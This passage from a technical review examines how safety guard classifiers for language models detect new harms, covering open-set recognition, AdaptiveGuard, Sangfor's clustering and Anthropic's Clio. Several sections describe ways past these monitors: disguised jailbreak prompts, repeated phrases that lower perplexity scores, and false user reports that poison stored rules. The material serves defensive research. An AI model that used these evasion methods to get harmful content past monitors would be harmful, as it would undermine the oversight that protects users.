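OpenAI tested its models with several policies in the prompt at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right for every policy. On this measure, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, the 20-billion-parameter version 43.6% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. Accuracy on each policy is probably much higher. If a model judges each of $n$ policies correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets all of them right with probability $p^n$. A score of 46.3% would then mean 86% accuracy per policy with five policies,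 or 93% with ten. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies or the accuracy with one policy at a time, so these scores don't show whether the policies interfered with each other.

Hoover and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They sorted their test conversations by the number of rules in the policy and found that accuracy fell as policies grew longer. The general Qwen3 models dropped below 50% accuracy, which is chance level, at about 30 rules. Training on varied policies helped the larger models most. DynaGuard-1.7B dropped below 50% at 35 rules, while the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions handled policies of up to 91 rules, the longest in the test.

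This evidence is indirect because each policy length comes with different conversations, and those for the longer policies may have been harder. Most guards also have 10 to 30 categories, so adding one more is a much smaller change than going from one rule to 40.

A developer can measure the interference directly, without training. Suppose a guard flags 450 of 500 old harmful conversations under the old policy. The developer adds the gambling definition and runs the same conversations again. The guard now misses 12 of the 450 and flags 3 that it missed before. Since the weights are the same, the new text must have caused the changes, provided that the developer compares the guard's scores rather than sampled answers. The developer can then reword the definition and repeat the test. The same comparison on harmless conversations would show whether false alarms have increased.

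Judging each category in a separate prompt avoids interference, because the prompts for the old categories don't change. Hoover and colleagues labelled their training data this way because general models are most accurate when they judge one rule at a time. ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian also take one category per prompt. But 15 categories require 15 runs of the model for each message, and false alarms add up, as they do with separate detectors. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the AEGIS2.0 policy, Granite Guardian found 91% of the correct categories for harmful prompts, but only 14% of the categories it named were correct. For ShieldGemma, 55% to 61% were correct, so the problem depends on the guard model as well as the method.

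*SingGuard* describes a way to reduce the computation. The guard processes the message once, then checks all the rules in parallel. Each rule is hidden from the others so that they don't interfere, but false alarms can still accumulate.

### Storing rules from user reports

So far, a person has had to notice the new harm and write its definition. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, automated the writing. Their guard is a general language model whose weights never change. Users report its mistakes, and the system turns the reports into written rules:

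1. A larger language model rewrites each reported mistake as a general rule with a recommendation to allow or refuse. One such rule is that sharing public information is acceptable even for people in confidential roles.
2. Where similar cases have different correct answers, the system also writes narrower rules for each side of the boundary.
3. When a new message arrives, the system retrieves the rules closest to it in meaning and adds them to the guard's prompt.
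4. If it finds no suitable rule, the guard judges the message as it did originally.

The last step limits how much a new rule can harm the detection of older categories, because the rule can affect only the messages for which the system retrieves it. A definition in a fixed policy is in the prompt for every message.

A general rule based on one report could easily be wrong, so LiSA uses it only once there is enough evidence. If later cases have supported a rule $s$ times and contradicted it $c$ times, LiSA models the rule's accuracy as $\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+c)$ and uses a low quantile of that distribution as the rule's confidence. At the 5% quantile, for example, a rule with one supporting case and no contradictions has a confidence of 0.22, and a rule with ten supporting cases and no contradictions has 0.76. One contradiction would lower the second rule's confidence to 0.66. Rules that allow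 content and rules that refuse it have separate thresholds, so a developer can require more evidence before permitting something.

Kim and colleagues simulated several days of use on two privacy benchmarks and one benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guard, average macro F1 rose from 0.818 without stored rules to 0.962 at the end of the simulation. When they mislabeled a fifth of the reports, the score still reached 0.917. Removing the confidence requirement lowered that score to 0.854, so most of the benefit under noisy reports depended on the requirement.

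LiSA was scored on further cases from the benchmarks that supplied the reports. The results show that it learns local rules well, but not whether those rules weaken detection of unrelated harms. The guards were also general models, which tend to follow the prompt. A guard fine-tuned on a single policy might ignore the retrieved rules, as Liu and colleagues' model ignored the financial categories.

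The simulated reports covered both harmless requests that the guard blocked and harmful ones it allowed. Real users have good reason to complain when a guard blocks a harmless request, but someone who gets help with a scam is unlikely to report it. A system that learns mainly from complaints would collect many rules for allowing content and few for refusing it. Attackers could also file false complaints, and a coordinated campaign is harder to outvote than the randomly scattered wrong labels in the simulation. A developer using LiSA to add harms would therefore need reports from moderators or attack tests as well as from users.

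## Classifiers that can answer "none of the above"

All the updates so far begin when someone, even just a user reporting a mistake, notices a new harm. Until then, a guard labels any message outside its harm categories as safe, with no sign that the message might be a new kind of harm. To flag such messages, the guard would need another label for those that resemble neither the listed harms nor the harmless conversations it trained on. Researchers have studied such classifiers for over a decade, mostly with pictures, under the name open-set recognition.

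### Thresholding the top probability

In the standard experiment, researchers train a classifier on some of a dataset's classes and test it on all of them. For example, *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) trained on six classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and held back the other four. The classifier scores each test image on how likely it is to belong to a known class, and AUC measures how well those scores rank images from known classes above images from unseen ones. The result depends on which classes the researchers hold back, so they average it over five splits.

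The simplest score is the classifier's highest probability. The network computes a number called a logit, $z_j$, for each class $j$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(j\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The developer picks a threshold, such as one that accepts 95% of images from known classes, and the classifier outputs "unknown" whenever its highest probability falls below it. This works if the classifier spreads probability across several known classes when an input is unfamiliar.

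### High confidence far from the training data

Suppose a classifier knows two harms, weapons and fraud, and describes each request with two numbers. The first number, $x_1$, averages 1 for weapons and −1 for fraud. The second reflects the style of the request and averages 0 for both. Both numbers have a standard deviation of 1 within each category. If the two harms are equally common, the best possible classifier has logits $x_1$ and $-x_1$, so

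$$P(\text{weapons}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x_1}}$$

The classifier assigns an average weapons request a 0.88 probability of being about weapons. A request for help running an illegal casino lands at $x_1 = 10$, nine standard deviations from the average weapons request and 11 from the average fraud request. The classifier assigns it a 0.999999998 probability of being about weapons, because it only compares the two categories and the request is closer to weapons than to fraud, although it is far from both.

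Scheirer and colleagues gave this problem a formal definition in 2013, which Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, restate. A classifier that assigns a class to regions far from all its training data takes a risk there, even if it makes no mistakes on the training data. For class $k$, the open-space risk is

$$R_O=\frac{V_k(\text{far})}{V_k(\text{far})+V_k(\text{near})}$$

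Here $V_k(\text{far})$ is the volume of open space, far from the training examples, that the classifier assigns to class $k$. $V_k(\text{near})$ is the volume it assigns to the class around the examples. The ratio is the share of the class's region that has no training data nearby. If weapons examples fill an area of 4 and the classifier labels an area of 100 as weapons, the risk is 96/100 = 0.96. Shrinking the labeled area to 5 lowers the risk to 1/5 = 0.2. In the example above, the classifier labels everything with $x_1 > 0$ as weapons. That area is unlimited, so the risk approaches 1.

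Training then minimizes $R_O + \lambda R_\epsilon$, where $R_\epsilon$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda$ is the weight on that error. Scheirer and colleagues' first method confined each class to the space between two parallel planes, but that space is still unlimited in the other directions.

The formula measures volume, so it counts every empty region as equally dangerous, regardless of where new classes are likely to appear. It also assigns no risk to a new class whose examples fall among the training examples.

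### Energy and distance scores

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits and ignores their overall size. Two other scores keep that information. One is simply the highest logit. The other, the energy score, combines all the logits:

$$E(x)=-\ln\sum_i e^{z_i}$$

An input with large logits has low energy and counts as familiar.

Distance scores use the network's features instead, the numbers from which it computes the logits. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the nearest class average, relative to how much each feature normally varies:

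$$d(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the input's feature vector, $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. A displacement of 2 adds 4/4 = 1 along a feature with variance 4, but 4/0.25 = 16 along one with variance 0.25. AdaptiveGuard is a working guard that uses a distance score.

The table shows all three scores for the example, with the sign of the energy reversed so that a higher number means more familiar.

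| Request | Position | Top probability | Negative energy | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weapons request | (1, 0) | 0.88 | 1.13 | 0 |
| Request on the border of weapons and fraud | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Illegal casino | (10, 0) | 1.00 | 10.00 | 81 |
| New harm in an unusual style | (1, 10) | 0.88 | 1.13 | 100 |
| New harm that resembles weapons requests | (1, 0.5) | 0.88 | 1.13 | 0.25 |

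A probability threshold of 0.7 rejects only the borderline request, the one unusual case here that belongs to known categories. The energy score ranks the casino request as the most familiar. Real networks usually do better, because images from unseen classes tend to produce smaller features and logits. The distance score catches two of the three new harms but misses the last.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, combined distances with softmax in a method called OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class to a trained network without retraining it:

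1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure each of those images' distance from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.
3. For a new image, take the ten classes with the highest logits. Use the distributions to estimate how likely the image is to be an outlier for each class, and lower that class's logit accordingly.
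4. Add up everything removed from the logits and use the total as the logit of the unknown class.
5. Apply softmax to all the classes, including the unknown one. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Suppose a guard's logits are 6 for fraud and 2 for privacy, so softmax gives fraud a probability of 0.98. The request is far from the usual examples of both, and step 3 removes 80% of the first logit and 50% of the second. The logits are now 1.2 and 1.0, and the unknown class gets the amounts removed, 4.8 + 1.0 = 5.8. Softmax now gives "unknown" a probability of 0.98.

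Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 photographs from 1,000 known classes, 15,000 from 360 unseen classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look unrecognisable but which the network classifies with very high probability. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than the best probability threshold and 9,847 more than the network without rejection. It was especially good at rejecting fooling images, so these totals may overstate its benefit for real new classes.

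OpenMax provably limits open-space risk, measured in the space of logits, but the proof doesn't guarantee that a new class will land far from the old ones in that space. OpenMax often accepted images from unseen classes that were close variants of known ones, such as another kind of shark.

### How far a better classifier closes the gap

Vaze and colleagues asked whether specialized methods were necessary. They trained the ordinary classifier for longer, with more varied images and softer target labels, and then scored each image by its top logit instead of its top probability. The table gives AUC in percent.

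| Dataset | Earlier baseline | Better training | Better training and top logit | Best specialized method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 88.6 | 96.0 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 95.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 20 known classes and 180 unseen | 57.7 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 79.3 |

Most of the improvement came from training. Across datasets and methods, accuracy on known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUC for detecting unseen ones. Vaze and colleagues suggest that a more accurate classifier is also better calibrated, meaning its probabilities more closely match how often it is right, so a low probability is a more reliable sign of an unseen class.

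New classes were still harder to detect when they resembled the old ones. With birds, AUC was 88.3% for unseen species that differed clearly from the known ones and 79.3% for similar species. On ImageNet, choosing more similar unseen classes lowered AUC by five to six points, while increasing their number from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by about 0.6 points.

Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, found that specialized methods can lose their advantage when unseen classes resemble known ones. In their easy test, the known classes were dog breeds and the unseen ones included vehicles and food. In the hard test, known and unseen classes came from the same broad groups. The table shows the percentage of known images classified correctly when the threshold lets 10% of unseen-class images through. The last two rows add "outliers"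 to the training data, which are images from other classes for which the network learns to give every known class the same probability.

| Method | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 55.0 | 54.0 |
| Top logit | 65.6 | 51.9 |
| OpenMax | 61.6 | 54.6 |
| Top probability, trained with outliers | 66.7 | 56.8 |
| OpenMax, trained with outliers | 67.2 | 57.4 |

In the hard test, the top logit had a higher AUC than the top probability (83.6% compared with 80.1%) but did worse at this threshold. A guard has to run at one threshold, so a higher AUC doesn't guarantee that it will work better in practice.

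Training with outliers mostly taught the network to reject the kinds of outliers it was trained on. In the hard test, it raised the top-probability result by 22 points when the images to reject came from the outlier classes, and by less than three when they came from classes the network had never seen. A developer who adds an "other harms" category to a guard could similarly expect it to detect the kinds of harm used as examples well but improve little on the rest.

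### Whether these scores answer the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) questions the whole approach. It argues that a low top probability means the classifier can't choose between known classes and a large distance means the input has unusual features, neither of which is the same as the input belonging to a new class.

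A classifier learns only the features that help it separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so the features of the two overlapped. As a result, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

A classifier can also be uncertain about inputs from classes it knows. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network can reasonably divide its probability among them. Li and colleagues found that scores based on logits separated these photographs from images of unseen classes with an AUC of only about 0.6. Many harmful conversations belong to several categories, so a guard that divides its probability among categories would have the same problem.

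Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error any distance score could avoid. They trained a linear classifier on features from both known and unseen images, although a real detector never has the unseen ones, and treated its remaining errors as unavoidable. These errors came to over five points of AUC on the most difficult set, even for a very large network trained on internet-scale data. A detector with a curved boundary might avoid some of them. They also used the unseen images to identify which features mattered. Using only those features raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but the best features for one set of unseen images made detection worse on others.

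The usual remedies have limits too:

- Adding a "none of the above" class worked only for things that resembled its examples. After training on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, a network rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
- Training with outliers lowered accuracy by over 10% when known classes appeared in altered images. A guard trained this way might become worse at recognising a familiar harm in a new disguise.
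- Some methods measure how much the model's possible parameter values disagree about an input. With more data on the known classes, the disagreement shrinks, and unknown inputs stop standing out.

These results show that a score can't prove an input is new. The scores are still useful, since the top logit's AUCs of 83% to 99% on Vaze and colleagues' four datasets above are far better than chance. Li and colleagues also find that pretraining on many classes generally helps.

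### Changes of style and changes of meaning

Text can be unfamiliar because it is written differently or because it is about something else. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, call the first a background shift and the second a semantic shift. Their model divides a text into semantic features $s$, which depend on its class, and background features $b$, which don't. The class probabilities are then

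$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{p(b)\,p(s\mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(b)\,p(s\mid y')\,P(y')}=\frac{p(s\mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(s\mid y')\,P(y')}$$

The background term cancels, so changing the style does not change the ideal classifier's probabilities. This is why, in the earlier example, the new harm in an unusual style had the same top probability as an average weapons request.

The alternative is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on the known texts predicts a given text. If the model gives each token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Perplexity depends on everything in the text, including style. The table compares the two scores by AUC in percent.

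| Known texts | New texts | Main change | Top probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | Meaning | 78.9 | 60.2 |
| Four kinds of Wikipedia entry | Ten other kinds | Meaning | 88.8 | 75.4 |
| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Style | 66.2 | 97.9 |
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Style | 57.5 | 98.7 |
| Film reviews | The same, minimally edited to reverse the opinion | Meaning | 63.7 | 53.5 |
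| Logic questions | The same, with a phrase repeated five times | Style | 51.6 | 19.6 |

Top probability did better on new topics, and perplexity did better in 11 of 12 comparisons between sources of text. Perplexity did poorly on new topics because the language and format stayed the same, so most of each text was still predictable. Top probability did poorly on the business reviews partly because the classifier's high confidence was justified. Its accuracy was 94.4% on those reviews and 93.8% on the film reviews it was trained to classify.

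In the last row, perplexity did far worse than guessing, because repeated text is easy for language models to predict. An attacker could add repeated phrases to make a strange message look ordinary.

Sangfor's new threats included both kinds of change. A perplexity score would probably flag harmful requests in classical Chinese, because most traffic is in modern language. It would be less likely to flag gambling requests in everyday language, where only the subject is new. A developer would need more than one score to catch both.

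### When detection is possible at all

A detector learns from known inputs only, and has to reject unknown inputs whose distribution it has never sampled. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extending work they published in 2022, asked when this can succeed. They call detection learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error as the training data grow, for every combination of known and unknown distributions in a given family. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is unknown, the error is

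$$R^{\alpha}=(1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}+\alpha R^{\text{out}}$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is the error on known inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ is the error on unknown ones.

Detection isn't learnable if the family includes every possible distribution, because known and unknown inputs can overlap. Suppose 10% of known requests and 30% of unknown ones are indistinguishable from each other. If half of all requests are unknown, rejecting these requests adds 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 to the error and accepting them adds 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15, so the detector should reject them. If only a tenth are unknown, rejecting adds 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 and accepting adds 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03, so it should accept them. The detector can't learn which case applies from the training data, because they contain no unknown requests.

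Fang and colleagues proved that, even without overlap, standard neural networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A guard that reads messages of limited length meets this condition, but the number of possible messages is so large that the result offers little practical reassurance. The researchers found more useful positive results under narrower assumptions, such as when there are only a few possible distributions of known data, and concluded that no single detector will work everywhere.

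Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, they show that detection becomes learnable if a minimum distance separates all known inputs from all unknown ones. The detector can then accept anything within that distance of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an unknown input, and with more examples it wrongly rejects fewer known ones. If the known inputs also lie within a region of limited size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

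That number can be enormous. Dividing a square into cells a tenth as wide takes 100 cells, but dividing a ten-dimensional cube the same way takes ten billion. A language model's vectors have thousands of dimensions. Real data occupy only a small part of that space, which may be why detectors do better in practice than the worst-case theory suggests.

The required gap often doesn't exist for guards, because a harmless request and a harmful one can use identical words, as with questions about growing pathogens for vaccines.

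### What an unfamiliar message tells a guard

A message can be unfamiliar but harmless. New slang, a new software product or a language rare in the training data could produce a high distance score.

A newly defined harm can also look familiar to a classifier. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define a semantic shift as a change in the relation between inputs and their correct labels, and note that it can happen while the inputs stay the same. Adding gambling facilitation to a policy can cause such a shift, because it makes some old "safe" labels wrong. No score calculated from the messages alone can detect the change, and a guard trained on the old labels has learned to treat gambling requests as normal.

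Rejected conversations should therefore be reviewed rather than blocked. Suppose a guard receives 100,000 conversations, of which 100 contain a harm nobody has defined. A novelty score flags 60 of these, along with 4,995 (5%) of the other 99,900. Only about 1.2% of the 5,055 flagged conversations are harmful, so blocking them all would stop about 83 harmless conversations for every harmful one. But a random sample of the same size would contain only about five harmful conversations, so reviewers would find the new harm about 12 times as often by checking the flagged ones.

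The other 40 harmful conversations look ordinary. Reviewers who read only what the score flags would never see them, so they should also spend some time reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations.

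## AdaptiveGuard: learning from inputs that look unfamiliar

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that flags prompts that look different from the guard's training data and immediately trains the guard on them, without reviewers. The researchers worked with Transurban, a toll road operator whose customer service assistant runs on a language model.

AdaptiveGuard focuses mainly on familiar harms in new disguises. In a preliminary test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard caught 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% when the same prompts were rewritten in three disguises.

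### How the guard flags a prompt and learns from it

1. The developer trains GPT-2, a 2019 language model with only 137 million parameters, to label prompts as safe or unsafe. The training data are 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts from the Aegis dataset.
2. The same training run includes 17,176 disguised prompts from another dataset. They don't affect the safe-or-unsafe loss, but they teach the model to score disguised prompts differently from ordinary ones.
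3. The developer computes the average features of the safe prompts and of the unsafe ones. For each new prompt, the system measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearer average.
4. The system flags the prompt if that distance is greater than the distances of 99% of the training prompts.
5. It then updates the guard on the flagged prompt, using LoRA.

Step 2 uses the energy score $E(x)$, which is low for familiar inputs. The full training loss is

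$$L=\tfrac12 L_{\text{label}}+\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{disguised}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big]\Big)$$

where $L_{\text{label}}$ is the usual classification loss. The other terms push the energy of ordinary prompts below $m_{\text{in}}$ and that of disguised prompts above $m_{\text{out}}$. If $m_{\text{in}}$ is −5, an ordinary prompt with an energy of −3 adds 2² = 4 to the average, and one with an energy of −6 adds nothing.

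### Flagging disguised prompts

Yang and colleagues tested the detector on 1,050 harmful prompts disguised in ten ways and 954 ordinary prompts, some harmful and some harmless. It flagged disguised prompts with a recall of 95.5% and a precision of 96.8%, for an F1 of 96.1%. The energy score was a worse detector, even though the training had shaped it directly.

These figures imply that the detector also flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%, although the threshold was meant to flag about 1%. The features probably fit the model's training prompts more closely than new ones, so a threshold set on training data produces more false alarms than intended.

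The ten disguises may not have been entirely new to the detector either, because it had already trained on thousands of disguised prompts in step 2. Yang and colleagues don't report whether those prompts used any of the ten disguises, or how well the detector works without step 2. Bisgin and colleagues found that training a classifier with outliers helped it far more in rejecting the kinds it had trained on than in rejecting other kinds.

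The test also has no harmless prompts in unusual forms. Yang and colleagues trained only on prompts under 100 characters, to match what Transurban's customers usually type. Many disguises wrap a harmful request in a long block of text, so the detector could have done well partly by flagging long prompts. If so, a customer who pasted in a long email about a toll invoice might also trigger an update.

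### Learning an attack in two updates

For each disguise, the researchers held back 50 prompts for testing and used the rest for updates, one prompt at a time. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate on the held-back prompts after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard models updated the same way. Fixed templates were the easiest to learn because every prompt in the group repeats much of the same text. Encoded text and a language rare in the training data took longer, up to 38 updates.

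AdaptiveGuard classified a prompt in 0.01 seconds and needed 1.3 GB of memory to train. The larger Llama Guard took 1.10 seconds and needed 27.1 GB.

But every update prompt and every held-back prompt was harmful, so a guard can get a perfect score by learning to call everything unsafe. Sangfor's updates prevent this shortcut by including harmless requests that a language model disguised in the same way as the harmful ones. AdaptiveGuard's updates had no such examples, so the only way to detect the shortcut is to look at how the updated guard handled ordinary prompts.

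### What the retention scores can show

Yang and colleagues measured retention on the same 954 ordinary prompts, of which 640 are harmful and 314 harmless. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes all of the guard's weights. The last column of the table shows calculated results for a guard that calls every prompt unsafe.

| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Everything unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
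| Held-back attacks caught, median | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Held-back attacks caught, lowest of ten disguises | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| F1 on ordinary prompts, median | 85.2% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| F1 on ordinary prompts, range | 84.8–85.6% | 80.0–80.1% | 80.3% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that LoRA preserves earlier knowledge better than full fine-tuning. The table suggests a more serious problem, that full fine-tuning may have produced a guard that flags nearly everything. That guard's F1 was almost identical after ten very different attacks, and was about what a guard would score without reading the prompts. The updated 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, the best of the baselines, also had a median F1 of 80%.

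This reading assumes that F1 was calculated with harmful prompts as the positive class. The paper says only that the score accounts for both classes. If the score is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, a guard that flagged everything would score about 40%, and 80% would be a respectable result.

LoRA's F1 of 85% is better evidence of retention, and it changed by no more than 0.4 points during the updates. But F1 can stay the same while a guard becomes much stricter. For example, a guard might catch 512 of the 640 harmful prompts before an update and wrongly flag 50 of the 314 harmless ones, then catch 576 and wrongly flag 136 afterward. F1 would be 85.2% both times, although the false positive rate would have risen from 16% to 43%. Training on harmful prompts alone pushes a guard to become stricter in this way, so supporting Yang and colleagues' claim of minimal forgetting requires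 both error rates as well as F1.

The comparison may also depend on the size of the updates. The researchers say they used the same setup for both methods. If they used LoRA's learning rate for full fine-tuning too, each prompt probably changed the guard much more than it did under LoRA, and a lower rate might have narrowed the gap.

### Ten attacks in a row

In the main experiments, the researchers reset the guard to its original weights before each new attack. Each retention score therefore shows the effect of about 50 updates on a single attack, while a deployed guard would accumulate updates from every attack.

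Yang and colleagues also ran a version without resets, in which one guard learned all ten attacks in turn. It caught 100% of the held-back prompts for every attack. When they stopped training on each attack as soon as the guard caught 95% of that attack's test prompts, the average score was 98% and the lowest was 86%. They take this as evidence that the guard remembers earlier attacks.

However, the AdaptiveGuard paper describes testing the guard on each attack right after training it on that attack. The results therefore don't show whether the guard still caught the first attack after learning the tenth, and Chaudhry and colleagues' measure of forgetting requires that information.

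The main danger here is probably that the guard becomes too strict, rather than that it forgets an earlier attack. The correct answer was "unsafe" for all ten attacks, so an overly strict guard would still catch every old one. The sequential run used 492 harmful prompts for updates when training wasn't stopped early, but Yang and colleagues don't report a score on ordinary prompts at the end of the run. A developer would need that score more than any other before leaving such a system running.

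### AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's threats

Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on the six threats that Sangfor's guard learned in 2026. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Threat | Sangfor's original guard | AdaptiveGuard | Sangfor's version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.68 | 93.59 | 96.24 |
| Territorial claims | 21.56 | 18.80 | 99.12 |
| Physical-harm misinformation | 60.96 | 70.05 | 99.22 |
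| Gambling | 52.42 | 86.35 | 98.20 |
| Role play | 84.13 | 94.49 | 97.87 |
| Mathematical notation | 57.95 | 92.52 | 97.00 |

AdaptiveGuard's detector flagged nothing for territorial claims or physical-harm misinformation, so the guard was not updated for either. One harmful example is a question about whether hot pot restaurants in Chongqing have switched to Korean chili paste, now that the city belongs to South Korea. It reads like an ordinary question about food. The guard's F1 of 18.80 on territorial claims means it caught roughly one in ten of the false ones. Even its F1 of 70.05 on physical harm is low, since a guard that flagged every conversation in that test set would have scored 82.

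For the other four threats, the detector flagged between 20% and 60% of the examples in Sangfor's training batch. One of these threats was gambling, so a new harm in plain language can look unfamiliar to the detector. Ming and colleagues trained AdaptiveGuard on the whole batch for these threats, including the examples its detector had not flagged. Its scores on them show what a LoRA update can do with good data, but the detector alone would have supplied much less of that data.

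The comparison comes from the developers of a rival system, who had a reason to want AdaptiveGuard to do badly. They don't report the detector's threshold or its false alarms. But they gave AdaptiveGuard the full batch, which helped it, and its failure on the two threats fits a known weakness of distance scores, which miss new harms that resemble familiar text.

The same experiment offers some evidence about forgetting, which Yang and colleagues' paper lacks. Ming and colleagues describe AdaptiveGuard as continually fine-tuning the deployed guard. If that guard was Sangfor's original version, its score fell by less than one point on each of three general benchmarks, stayed the same on one and rose on two. The largest loss was on Aegis 2.0, from 86.52 to 85.61. Sangfor's batches were about half harmless, so LoRA seems to preserve old abilities fairly well when the new data contain both harmful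 and harmless examples. Ming and colleagues don't say whether they trained one guard on the threats in sequence or a separate copy for each.

### Sangfor's search for unnamed harms

Sangfor uses a different distance score to look for harms that nobody has named. A separate language model, BGE-M3, converts each conversation into a vector that represents its meaning. The system then finds the ten closest conversations in the guard's training data and averages their distances:

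$$s(x)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{x'\in N(x)}\big(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\big)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the vector for conversation $x$, and $N(x)$ is the set of its ten nearest training conversations. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. An average cosine of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1, and an average of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5.

To set the threshold, the system scores each training conversation the same way, by comparing it with the others. It then keeps new conversations that score above the 99th percentile of those scores. This would keep 1% of traffic only if traffic looked just like the training data. AdaptiveGuard's similar threshold flagged 3.5% of ordinary prompts, and real traffic could differ more from Sangfor's mostly purpose-made training data than those prompts did from AdaptiveGuard's.

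The system next groups the conversations it has kept and sends any cluster of at least 30 to Sangfor's security staff. They decide whether the cluster shows a new harm, a harmless change in how people use the product, or noise. If it shows a new harm, its conversations become the examples for the next update. Sangfor recalculates the threshold after each update, so a harm the guard has learned stops counting as new.

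This design should detect new topics better than AdaptiveGuard does. AdaptiveGuard takes its features from a classifier trained only to tell safe from unsafe, which may ignore differences between topics that don't help with that task. Similarly, Li and colleagues' network, trained without dogs, confused them with cats. A general model of meaning isn't trained for such a narrow task, so it should keep those differences. Comparing a conversation with its nearest neighbours also works when the training data covers many separate topics, which two averages summarize poorly.

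However, the score does not depend on the labels of the training conversations. A request for betting advice would look familiar if the training data contained similar requests labelled "safe". False advice about a gas leak has nearly the same subject and vocabulary as correct advice, so their vectors may be close together. Ming and colleagues say that unaddressed harms lie far from the training data in meaning, but they publish no novelty scores for their six threats. This method might also have missed the two harms that AdaptiveGuard missed.

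They also don't report any harm that the clusters revealed first. They say customers find most such gaps, and give the example of a bank that noticed gambling requests getting past the guard. The clustering is therefore a reasonable design with no published success so far. Ming and colleagues point out that requiring human confirmation also makes it harder for an attacker to corrupt the guard with misleading messages, which is a risk with AdaptiveGuard's automatic updates.

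### Clio and misuse that single messages don't reveal

Anthropic has published more about what its clustering tool found. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that doesn't look for unfamiliar messages at all. It sorts a whole sample of traffic into groups, and people look through the groups for anything worrying:

1. Claude summarizes each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted.
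2. The system converts the summaries into vectors and groups similar ones.
3. Claude writes a title and description for each group.
4. The system arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy, which analysts can browse.

On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right broad category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

One large group that Clio found contained requests from many accounts for search engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. A guard that classifies one conversation at a time could not have caught the operation, however well trained, because the evidence was the similarity between accounts. Clio also led investigators to accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

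Anthropic also used Clio to look for risks it hadn't anticipated when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its policy already banned. Tamkin and colleagues say the computer-use runs helped them understand harms and refine their safeguards, but they don't name a new category of harm from either search. Most of the published findings are unforeseen ways of breaking existing rules.

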